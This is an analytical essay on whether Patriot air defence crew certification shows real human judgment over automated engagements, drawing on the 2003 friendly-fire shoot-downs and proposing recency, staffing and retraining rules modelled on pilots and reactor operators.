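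"Positive human control" is an older requirement and is no clearer. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot and similar systems had operated under it for roughly 20 years. As support, he quotes a law from the late 1980s that barred federal agencies from developing certain command systems that could open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". But the law covered strategic defences that attack ballistic missiles early in their flight, whereas Patriot intercepts them on the way down. Hawley doesn't explain how the requirement came to cover Patriot. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army designed or used air defence systems.

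American allies use similar language. The Cove, a professional education site run by the Australian Army, compares several versions. Britain's rules call for "appropriate human oversight", and a wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A United Nations expert group in Geneva has been trying to agree on the elements of a treaty or other instrument. Its 2025 working draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In a joint statement that September, 42 states supported negotiating from that draft.

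What these texts require depends mostly on how "appropriate" is interpreted. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a crew facing twenty ballistic missiles can't give each shot the attention it would give a single unidentified aircraft. But it leaves each force to decide what its crews must be able to do, and a force with a certification programme will naturally cite that programme as evidence that its crews meet the standard.

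### From a certificate to a judgment

To rely on a certificate during an attack, a commander has to accept a chain of claims:

1. On a certain date, certain people met a set standard in a number of practice battles.
2. Those people could still meet it today.
3. The crew on duty consists of the same people, or of others who work together equally well.
4. A crew that can handle the practice battles can also handle a case unlike any of them.
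5. The crew will have enough information, time and authority to act on what it understands.

The certificate establishes the first claim, and the commander has to assume the rest.

As time passes after certification, it becomes less certain that the people certified could still meet the standard. Skills fade at different rates in different people, so their ranking changes too. In the simulated naval battle, scores at the end of training only weakly predicted scores eight weeks later.

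Certification is also less informative after a crew changes. In the battalion programme that Hawley and Mares describe, a soldier reached Table VIII as part of a designated crew. When the assistant leaves, the replacement may hold a valid certificate, but nobody has tested the new pair together. Certification does not distinguish a pair of certified veterans from a pair of certified beginners.

Operators can lose certified skills through lack of practice even if they work every day and no one has left the crew, because months on alert may not include a single doubtful track. The certificate is then a fair guide to how they handle routine work, but not to how well they can judge a track when the computer is wrong.

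A unit may also receive new software after its crews certify, in which case their certification shows only that they could supervise the previous version.

### Why a familiar test says little about a strange case

Even on the day of the test, a crew would find it difficult to apply what it learned in practice battles to unfamiliar cases. Hawley and Mares explain why with the psychologist Gary Klein's model of expert decision-making. In this model, experts under time pressure notice cues that match a pattern they have met before and recall an action that worked, rather than listing their options and scoring each one. They then imagine carrying out that action, using their understanding of how the system behaves, and go ahead if nothing seems wrong.

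The method is fast, but it depends on what the expert has seen. In a new situation the cues may match nothing, or they may match the wrong pattern. A friendly jet descending towards a battery without an IFF reply shares several cues with an anti-radiation missile. A crew that has practised only against missiles will quickly and confidently identify the jet as one, and knowing the firing procedure well won't help it catch the mistake. For that, the crew needs to understand how the classification software works and when it goes wrong.

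Hawley and Mares also separate three kinds of performance. Operating the equipment depends on skill, following a procedure depends on rules, and solving a problem that no procedure covers depends on knowing how the whole system fits together. They thought most Army training stressed equipment and procedures and neglected problem-solving. Evaluators can easily mark the first two because the correct action is known in advance. A test of problem-solving has to include something the crew does not expect, so it stops working once crews learn what is in it.

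There is a statistical difficulty too. Suppose a certification exercise includes a few tracks that the computer has mislabelled, and the crew must catch all of them to pass. If the tracks are equally hard and the results are independent, a crew that catches a share p of such errors has a chance of pⁿ of passing a test with n of them:

| Share of errors the crew really catches | Passes with 3 errors | Passes with 10 errors | Passes with 29 errors |
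|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 70% | 34% | 3% | almost never |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 5% |
| 98% | 94% | 82% | 56% |

If the exercise contained three computer errors, a third of the crews that miss 30 per cent of such errors would pass. To be 95 per cent confident that a crew catches at least nine in ten, an evaluator would need to see it catch 29 in a row, and nearly half of even the excellent crews in the bottom row would fail that test. At the rate Graves and colleagues saw in training, 29 real decisions would take two to four weeks. The exercise would also need plenty of correctly labelled tracks, because otherwise a crew could pass by doubting every label.

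Certification still helps to identify unfit crews, because a crew that can't fight an ordinary air battle on the simulator is almost certainly unfit to fight a confusing one. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because routine competence is necessary for good judgment but does not guarantee it.

### What Army researchers found

The people who knew Patriot's Table VIII certification best did not think it proved much. Many of those Hawley's team interviewed after the 2003 shoot-downs called it a learner's permit, and Hawley and Mares described a crew at that level as a "novice" crew. They also identified Table VIII as the "limited standard" that the Army's board of inquiry had found inadequate for such a lethal weapon.

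A learner driver normally has to have an experienced driver in the next seat. Table VIII qualifies a Patriot unit to deploy, but an inexperienced operator in that unit may be sitting next to another inexperienced operator.

The four tables after Table VIII may not test a crew's judgment. The battalion's programme raised the difficulty of its practice battles from level 5 to 11 and then to 16, but a battle can become much more intense, with more attackers arriving closer together, without including any mislabelled tracks. A crew could therefore reach the top standard just by becoming faster and better organised. Hawley and Mares approved of the programme's structure but doubted that 270 days was long enough for the final certificate to show that a crew was competent.

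They warned that commanders "must not equate certification and qualification". They explained the fixed deadlines partly on administrative grounds, since a unit has to report its status and needs dates by which crews count as ready. They also told units to protect the integrity of their evaluations ("No rubber rulers!"). This hints that some evaluators stretch the standard to get a crew through, though they give no evidence of how often that happened.

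Hawley and Mares do not report how many interviewees used the phrase "learner's permit", and none of the interviewees had compared certified crews with uncertified ones in combat. But trainers have little reason to criticize a certificate that their own units award, so their opinion is more believable.

In 2005 and 2006, a unit trained on new Patriot software while Hawley's laboratory evaluated the human side. The unit completed its training events but did not meet its performance objectives. Hawley and Mares wrote their guide for unit commanders because this had "sounded an alarm bell".

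The case is directly relevant to Directive 3000.09. In 2006 an official could truthfully have certified that these soldiers "have been trained". A record of completed training events would have supported that statement, even though the soldiers could not do what the training was meant to prepare them for.

This account is less informative about certification by test. Hawley and Mares do not say which objectives the unit missed, by how much, or whether its crews held Table VIII at the time. They had already published criticism of Army training and may have been quick to see its faults. The evaluation system did work in one sense, because someone measured performance and noticed a shortfall that attendance records alone would not have shown.

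### "A de facto fully automated system"

After 35 years with Patriot, Hawley concluded that if a crew's training falls short, what it operates amounts to "a de facto fully automated system". If he is right, some crews that formally satisfy the rules add nothing to the decision to fire.

The claim becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose the computer proposes 1,000 engagements, of which 10 are mistakes:

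| Crew | Mistakes stopped (of 10) | Correct engagements stopped (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 |
| Stops 5% at random | 0.5 on average | 49.5 on average |
| Can tell the difference | 8 | 20 |

The crew that approves everything fits Hawley's description, and in semi-automatic mode it only adds a short delay. The crew that stops engagements at random still allows nearly all the wrong ones and also lets about 50 real attackers past, though an observer might take its interventions as proof of human control. A crew exercises judgment only if it is more likely to stop a wrong engagement than a right one, and a certificate for correct procedure does not measure that difference.

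A weak crew does not literally make an air defence system fully automated. The crew can still obey an order to hold fire, keep its launchers on standby, or leave the system in semi-automatic mode, and none of these human controls requires anyone to interpret a doubtful track. A weak crew can also add errors that the machine did not make. Aboard the Vincennes, the system correctly recorded the airliner's climb, but crew members reported it wrongly.

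Hawley bases the statement on experience, not on a test. If his later doubts are right and no realistic amount of training is adequate, his description applies to every Patriot crew, including veterans, and certification is only a small part of the problem. The claim is most convincing for engagements in which the track is ambiguous, time is short and the crew has never practised anything similar.

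The international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts reached a related conclusion in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence systems for the campaign group Drone Wars UK. They argued that operators often lack the understanding, situational awareness or time to question the machine's choices, and so keep a formal role with little real control. Their more original argument is that states, by using such systems for decades, have quietly set a low standard for acceptable human control, well before diplomats agreed on any wording.

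Nobody may have had to define "positive human control" because a crew at the console had always counted as exercising it, so each new system with such a crew counted too. But Bode and Watts relied on public sources and well-known disasters, including the Patriot cases that Hawley had studied, so their work doesn't independently measure how often operators fail. Like all accident studies, it also leaves out the bad engagements that operators prevented.

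### Certification as a minimum

A defender of the present system could reply that certification is meant to keep plainly unready people off the crews, not to prove good judgment, and that commanders then use what they know about each soldier. Battalion trainers watch their crews for months, and a good trainer knows which lieutenant freezes and which sergeant asks awkward questions.

Certification sets a minimum standard, and that minimum tends to become the goal. Hawley wrote that training before 2003 focused too much on getting crews certified for alert duty and too little on the skill the certificate was meant to represent. When a unit must deploy on a fixed date, a certified crew meets the staffing requirement, and a commander who thinks the crew needs three more months has no equivalent document to support that opinion.

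Informal knowledge of a crew is also lost when the people who hold it leave. A new battalion commander inherits a chart of completed tables. If certification is only a minimum, someone has to establish in another way whether the crew can exercise meaningful judgment, and Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to do so for a particular crew.

### Judgment at a higher headquarters

A crew may not need much judgment if someone above it decides whether to fire. The United States tried this in 2003. According to Hawley, after the loss of the F/A-18 the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the shot.

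A higher headquarters can know which friendly aircraft are in the air, which have lost their IFF and which are on the way home. Someone with that information might have recognised the Tornado as one of two jets returning to Kuwait. Moving the decision to fire up to headquarters also makes it harder for one confused crew to fire by itself.

Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission to fire, so the new rule in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, and Patriot units fired no more missiles in that campaign. The absence of further friendly fire therefore doesn't show that the Air Force judged tracks better than the crews had.

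A headquarters can avoid the delay by approving a whole class of targets in advance, such as anything the system classifies as a ballistic missile. The decision to fire then depends again on the computer's classification and whoever is monitoring it. The system had classified the false track that led to the F/A-18's loss as a ballistic missile.

A rule requiring headquarters to approve each shot also depends on working communications. The battery that shot down the Tornado had poor communications, so such a rule might have prevented that shot only because the crew couldn't reach headquarters. In a real missile attack, being unable to get approval could have gotten the crew killed. Headquarters may also see the same wrong label as the battery, since much of its information about the track comes from the battery's radar.

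Moving the decision up the chain of command does not remove the need for competent people either. The tactical director whose order led to the second shoot-down was already one level above the batteries. Officers at higher headquarters also certify, change jobs and go months without a difficult case, so any doubt about a Patriot crew's certificate applies to theirs. They may know less about how the radar fails.

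### If the machine errs less than an expert

The most radical reply is that human judgment may not be worth preserving if a system makes fewer mistakes than a skilled crew. In that case, it does no harm if certification fails to show that a crew can exercise judgment.

Ramos (2026) supports part of this in *We Shot the Wrong People*, despite arguing strongly for keeping humans in charge of lethal decisions in ground combat. Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings, including high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace, because sensors can more easily tell one thing from another in the sky.

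Ramos's experience also shows that a leader with expertise, authority, elite soldiers and several sources of information can still be wrong when all the sources agree on a mistake. In a 2009 firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. Ramos authorised the shot, and it wounded two Rangers.

The description of the sky fits some of Patriot's work, but not the crowded lower airspace of 2003. A system could be nearly perfect against ballistic missiles when the radar picture is clear but unreliable against aircraft in crowded airspace, so an average error rate would be misleading.

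Hawley accepts a high level of automation against a saturation attack, and the directive's exemption from senior review covers much the same situation. People then mainly decide when to use automatic mode, and a force that takes this view ought to say openly that no human judges the individual shots. It also needs to know whether the people who choose the mode understand its faults, which a certificate for fighting practice battles does not establish.

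### Who is responsible for an unready crew?

The Army board that recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in 2003 focused on the last person who could have stopped the missile. Inquiries often do this because the operator's action is the easiest to see. But blaming an operator for bad judgment is fair only if the operator was capable of good judgment at that moment, and operators usually don't choose how long their course lasts, when they are posted or who else is in the cabin.

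Operators bear some responsibility for admitting that they are out of practice. This duty is limited, because people can lose a skill without noticing, and holding a certificate encourages them to think they still have it. A junior soldier who reports being unready also leaves the crew short.

Battery and battalion commanders have more control. They choose who sits together, often choose the engagement mode and can find out who is new. A commander who puts two beginners on a night shift when veterans are available is responsible for that choice. But commanders can't lengthen a tour or refuse every transfer. Hawley and Mares addressed their warning about certification to unit commanders and training managers. The same guide described units as "turbulent places" with too many demands on their time, but these commanders and managers did not control the causes of the turbulence.

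Those causes lie with the Army as an institution and with the officials who decide how many batteries to send abroad. Under Directive 3000.09, the head of each service certifies that operators have been trained, a Pentagon under secretary oversees training policy, and the regional commanders must use the weapons in a way that fits the operators' training. All of them could meet these duties while the crew on shift was still unable to judge a doubtful track, and no office is accountable for that crew.

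According to Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, the 2026 presidential memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command, not with outside regulators. This suits decisions to fire, which pass down a clear line from commander to crew, better than it suits staffing. A personnel officer who moves an experienced sergeant to another base is outside that line, and may never learn that the move left a crew without anyone who understood the radar.

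Responsibility also depends on what Army leaders could foresee. Before 2003, they might have said they believed Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. After 2007, they could not plausibly say they had not been warned about the limits of Table VIII certification, because the Army's own laboratory had done the research at the request of two successive generals at Fort Bliss. An institution that keeps the same standard after such a warning bears more of the responsibility for what follows.

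A commander may still reasonably send an unready crew, and accept a higher risk of friendly fire, if the alternative is to leave a crowded base open to ballistic missiles. But the commander has to know that the risk exists. A certificate can hide it, because a crew that barely passed five months ago looks the same on a readiness chart as one that has trained on difficult cases every week.

Ramos immediately told a superior that the mistaken shot in Afghanistan was "my decision and my responsibility". Ramos was a platoon leader who had the experience to make the decision and had weighed the evidence. A lieutenant four months into the job could say the same after a Patriot shoot-down, and the Army might accept it without examining why that lieutenant was running the crew. Outsiders can't tell whether a staffing decision contributed to the 2003 and 2024 shoot-downs without knowing how much console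 time the people on duty had.

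## Which staffing and practice rules would keep crews competent?

In some civilian jobs, people who stop practising keep their licence but can't use it until someone has checked them again. A similar rule for air defence crews would deal with certificates that no longer reflect an operator's current skill. It would not give beginners experience or keep good operators in the unit, so those problems need staffing remedies.

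### Permission that runs out

The *Pilot qualification* section of the US Code of Federal Regulations bars an airline from using a pilot who has not made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, within the past 90 days. Requalifying is harder than staying current. The pilot must make three more take-offs and landings under a check pilot, including one take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and one landing from an instrument approach flown to the lowest limit the airline may use. The check pilot can also ask for more before declaring the pilot proficient.

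For other pilots, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Recent flight experience* section sets the same minimum before they may carry passengers. A private pilot who falls short can still fly a small aircraft alone by day. To fly by instruments, a pilot must have flown six approaches in the past six months and practised holding patterns and following electronic navigation signals. A pilot who has not met that requirement for more than six months must pass a proficiency check. A pilot using night-vision goggles may carry passengers after completing a set list of tasks in the past two months. A pilot who last did them three or four months ago may use the goggles only without passengers, and after four months needs a check or fresh practice.

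Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* rules, a nuclear reactor operator's licence covers one plant, lasts six years and ends if the operator leaves that employer. To keep the licence active, an operator at a power plant must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. Those shifts must be in a crew position that requires a licence, so office work at the plant doesn't count. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under supervision, in the position they will fill, before working independently again.

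Reactor operators also follow a requalification programme that restarts at least every two years and includes a written examination and a yearly operating test. The standard programme lists 27 kinds of operation and fault. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. They practise the other 15 every two years, including a malfunctioning automatic control system and a failed nuclear instrument. A plant can use its own programme instead if the regulator approves.

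A change of post can also end an operator's permission to work, as it does for air traffic controllers, who repeat their apprenticeship when they move to a new centre. Hawley and colleagues reported in 2006 that Israeli Patriot operators automatically lost alert status if they failed one of their periodic practical examinations. A commander short of people therefore did not have to choose between upholding the standard and filling the duty roster. Hawley and colleagues did not report how often the Israelis held these examinations or how many operators failed.

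| Job | To stay current | After a lapse, move or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | 3 take-offs and landings in type in 90 days | 3 more under a check pilot, one with an engine failure |
| Instrument pilot | 6 approaches and other tasks in 6 months | Proficiency check if out of date for over 6 months |
| Reactor operator | 7 eight-hour or 5 twelve-hour shifts a quarter, and a yearly test | 40 supervised hours if short of shifts |
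| Air traffic controller (2006) | – | On-the-job training starts again at a new centre |
| Israeli Patriot operator (2006) | Periodic hands-on examination | Automatic removal from alert duty after a failure |

### How long does a US Patriot certificate last?

Public accounts of Army practice describe habits more than rules. Robertson wrote in *ADA prepares for expeditionary force mission* (2014) that air defence units typically certify on Table VIII twice a year. The table is still in use, and a warrant officer at Fort Hood explains why it matters in DVIDS's *An Air Defense Tactician from 1-62 ADA* (2026).

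Besides the air battle, Robertson lists choosing a site, setting up the equipment, establishing communications and maintenance as parts of Table VIII. ShirleyJones (2025), in *Chief Explains Air Defense Artillery Table VIII*, calls it a test of a unit's collective ability. Certifying a unit twice a year therefore may not test each operator's judgment that often, and the unit could spend much of the event proving that it can move and set up its radar and launchers.

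The clearest published certification intervals are for the crews that reload Patriot launchers. According to AFCENT, the US Air Force's command in the Middle East, these crews certify 90 days after receiving a new member and every 180 days after that. It is unclear from these accounts whether the same limits apply in the control station, or whether replacing one operator cancels a console crew's certificate.

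The rule for retesting a crew after a member is replaced may matter more than the certificate's expiry date. In the earlier example of a unit with 24-month tours, about seven in ten crews of three would lose a member before their next test if they certified only twice a year. Requiring a test within 90 days of each change would help, but a changed crew could still go untested for half of the six-month period.

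Repeating the full certification after every crew change would be impractical. The example unit has enough certified operators for six crews and loses one person a month, so each crew would change about every six months. Graves and colleagues report that certification by the Army's outside evaluation team can take up to two weeks. A shorter check of the new pair would be more realistic, perhaps a few simulated battles under an experienced trainer. The crew would still take the full test on its normal date.

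### What should a Patriot rule count?

Requiring air defence operators to work the same minimum number of shifts as reactor operators would do little to keep them competent. The deployed operator in the earlier example, who saw an ambiguous track on one shift in ten, would meet the five-shift minimum in nine days, with a 59 per cent chance of seeing no ambiguous track in that time. The rule would mainly affect people who had been away from the console altogether.

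The list of faults is a better model. A Patriot version could require each operator to handle three situations every quarter, namely a friendly aircraft whose IFF has failed, a false missile track caused by radar interference, and an order to ready the launchers while the battery is in automatic mode. Trainers would have to vary the details and include many correctly labelled tracks, as in a certification test.

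Even then, the rule would only count practice. Gan and Gan criticise the aviation and nuclear rules for this, and argue that an organisation should first decide what share of errors its people must catch without the automated checker, then measure whether they can, and arrange practice to keep them at that level. The 90 days in the pilots' rule is a convenient interval that the regulation does not tie to any measured rate of skill loss. But a minimum amount of practice is easy to count and enforce, while a reliable test of judgment needs many difficult tracks for each crew. The Army could introduce the minimum first and use the results to find out how often operators need practice.

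Evaluators would also need a way to score judgment. Drzymala and colleagues point out that air battle evaluations often measure outcomes, such as whether the crew destroyed a missile or avoided friendly fire. A crew can get a good outcome by luck. The researchers proposed standard measures of the underlying skills, based on observable behaviour. In the F/A-18 case, for example, an evaluator could have scored whether the tactical director checked the batteries' mode before ordering the launchers to ready.

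A strict rule also requires spare people. Graves and colleagues report that a battery needs at least two certified crews to count as ready, and that working in 8-hour shifts could require three. If a battery with two crews removes one for failing a test, the other has to cover the whole day. The commander would then be under great pressure to waive the rule, and a tired crew might be more dangerous than an out-of-date one.

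Gan and Gan show how to calculate the size of the reserve. In their example, an organisation loses 10 per cent of its capability each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To avoid falling below the minimum, it has to start with 1.372 times that level. At the same rates, with each period lasting a quarter, a battalion that must always have 18 certified operators has to start with about 25. That number falls to 22, then 20, then 18 before the first replacements arrive in the fourth quarter. A battalion that already has people in training can start with fewer operators, but it still has to begin training replacements before there is a shortage.

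### Longer tours and retention pay

A longer console tour mainly addresses the loss of experienced people. This table extends the earlier example of 24 operators, each of whom takes six months to certify:

| | 24-month tour | 36-month tour |
|---|---|---|
| New operators needed each year | 12 | 8 |
| Certified at any time | 18 | 20 |
| Average time since certification | 9 months | 15 months |
| Chance that two certified operators both stay nine more months | 25% | 49% |

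The longer tour cuts the number of new operators needed each year by a third. If the unit still needs only 18 certified people, the number falls by 40 per cent, from 12 to 7.2, because each newcomer serves 30 months as a certified operator instead of 18. Trainers would have fewer beginners to teach and more time for everyone else.

Without retesting, however, longer tours also mean older certificates. This makes refreshers more necessary, especially for operators who spend much of the extra year without working on difficult tracks.

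The same numbers can be used to estimate a rough limit for retention pay. Suppose it costs $90,000 to train an operator (an invented figure) and the Army pays a bonus to everyone who stays for the third year. Training costs fall from $1.08 million a year to $648,000, which saves $432,000. Divided among 7.2 people, that is $60,000 each, or two-thirds of the cost of training one operator. A larger bonus would cost more than the training it saved, although the Army might still think the extra experience worth the money. Some operators would have stayed without the bonus, so the real limit is lower.

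The bonus would also have to depend on the soldier staying at the console. Otherwise the Army could pay it to someone who re-enlists and then moves off the crew to run a platoon.

Longer tours suit enlisted operators better than lieutenants, whose short time before promotion already has to cover other junior officers' jobs.

### Who should sit at the console?

Hawley and colleagues considered a Patriot operator's job as demanding as an Army aviator's, and suggested giving operators a career like that of aviation warrant officers. Commissioned officers who fly eventually become staff officers and commanders, while warrant officers remain aviators throughout their careers. The Army selects them carefully and expects them to become experts.

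Patriot already has such experts, but many of them work outside the crews. The 15 operators whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed averaged 2.9 years' experience with the system, while the eight trainers averaged 13 years and the four evaluators just over ten. Most of the trainers and evaluators were warrant officers. The sample is small, but it suggests that the Army could get more experienced crews by putting some warrant officers in the officer's seat, without creating a new specialty.

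If warrant officers replaced lieutenants in charge of crews, each battery would need two or three of them to cover every shift. They would have less time for training and technical work, and it would take years to produce more of them. Lieutenants would lose the job in which they learn how an air battle works, so a future battery commander might never have run a crew. A unit could limit this damage by giving warrant officers the most difficult shifts and letting lieutenants serve beside them.

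An easier rule would forbid pairing two beginners. In the example with 24-month tours, six of the 18 certified operators have held their certificate for less than six months. If the unit paired people at random, roughly one pair in nine would consist of two of these newer operators. The other 12 are enough to put a more experienced operator beside each of the six. This requires almost no extra resources, but it works only if commanders know how much console time each person has and the experienced operator is willing to interrupt.

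The RAND results suggest that selecting operators by aptitude can partly make up for a lack of experience, so it is most useful where tours are short. A battalion could also use aptitude scores to decide which of its soldiers to move to the console. However, the scores don't measure recent practice, and the soldiers who score best may be the ones other units and courses want most.

### Refreshers and coordination training

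The experiments suggest that refresher training that repeats a familiar battle does little to prepare crews for an unfamiliar one. Cobb and colleagues cite an analysis by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, which predicted that Patriot operators' performance would decline quickly if they went without practice. The prediction came from applying a general model of skill retention to a description of the task, not from retesting operators. According to the same analysis, practice may not improve the skills people have kept unless it adds novelty and challenge.

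Refreshers also need to cover where the system fails. Research that Hawley and colleagues reviewed found that people can manage imperfect automation if someone tells them in advance what kinds of error it makes and why. They concluded that the Army should test Patriot until it finds the conditions in which the system fails, tell crews frankly about them and expose crews to them in training. They doubted whether even well-prepared operators could always tell when to trust the system, and called for experiments to find out.

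Some of this practice doesn't need the real console. Graves and colleagues built a desktop course from unclassified scenarios in which soldiers gathered information and decided how to respond to a developing air threat. The 20 soldiers at Fort Bragg rated their own understanding and skills before and after taking it, and the ratings rose in all 11 areas, significantly in six. People often feel more capable just after finishing a course, so this is weak evidence that they would catch more errors. But a soldier in a staff job could use such a course without taking up simulator time, which makes frequent practice look feasible.

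Coordination training is meant for crews that keep changing. At present, according to Drzymala and colleagues, many crews work out how to share tasks by trial and error during simulated battles. Teaching them first how to divide the work, report to each other and spot a bottleneck might shorten the time they need to certify. This was one of the seven changes they proposed. The others included

- teaching operators why the system behaves as it does;
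- giving them an early picture of how their crew fits into the wider command;
- having them talk through the longer-term effects of an action away from the equipment;
- training the officer and assistant in each other's jobs before they deploy.

The researchers based these proposals on interviews, observations and earlier studies, and reported no trial of any of them. Coordination training helped helicopter crews whose members changed in one study, but did not improve the results of Patriot teams in another. The training is cheap enough that a brigade could test it properly by giving it to half of its new crews, chosen at random, and comparing how many errors the two groups catch.

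The Army has also set up advanced courses for selected people, including a six-week Patriot Top Gun course at Fort Sill. According to Fort Sill's *ADA Patriot Top Gun Course*, it grew partly out of repeated experiences in the Iraq war. Graves and colleagues describe its students as experienced warrant officers, captains, some majors, and first lieutenants about to be promoted. Those lieutenants will soon leave the officer's seat. The course may produce good advisers and planners, but a crew benefits only if a graduate comes back to teach that crew.

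### Limits for crews that are out of practice

A commander could restrict what an out-of-date crew may do instead of removing it, just as the goggles rule lets a pilot keep flying, but only without passengers. A recency rule would then be easier to obey, because the battery would still have someone at the console.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because a pilot who flies alone mostly puts himself at risk, whereas a Patriot crew can't send friendly aircraft away. The nearest equivalent to flying alone is to give the crew a sector or a period in which no friendly aircraft are due to fly. Where that isn't possible, the crew could set up and monitor the system but would need a current crew or the battalion to confirm a shot.

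The limit should depend on more than the computer's label. A rule that let an out-of-date crew fire at missiles but not at aircraft would have allowed both of the 2003 shoot-downs, because the computer had labelled both targets as missiles. A better rule might require confirmation for any single track that no other radar or warning supports, while leaving the crew free to fire during a confirmed raid. This rule could still delay the response to a real missile that arrives alone, so the restriction makes most sense at a base with several batteries, where an up-to-date crew can cover the same area.

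### The case for rotation

Armed services have good reasons to rotate people. Officers need varied postings because a future battery commander has to understand launchers, supply and soldiers as well as the console. Unpleasant postings have to be shared fairly. Soldiers who have spent a year in the Gulf need time at home, and without it more of them may leave the service. Faster rotation also trains more people. In the example, the 24-month tour produces 60 former operators in five years and the 36-month tour produces 40, a difference that could matter if a war requires more crews or kills some of the existing ones.

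Not all of these reasons require operators to leave the console. Relief from deployment depends on where someone serves, so an operator could move from a battalion in the Gulf to one in Texas and do the same job there after a short local apprenticeship like a controller's. Fairness between units also depends mainly on where people serve. Career breadth is a strong reason to move future commanders, but a weaker reason to move a sergeant or warrant officer who wants to remain an operator. The wider pool is useful only if former operators keep practising or can take a refresher before they are needed.

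A service could therefore rotate its lieutenants much as it does now while keeping most enlisted operators at the console for three years and a few specialists for much longer. But such rules would make air defence an exception to how the Army manages everyone else. Hawley and colleagues were not sure that the Army's personnel system could accommodate even a longer apprenticeship. They pointed to nuclear submarines and air traffic control, which have achieved very high reliability partly by putting safe daily operation above their parent organisations' general policies. This has sometimes brought them into conflict with those organisations.
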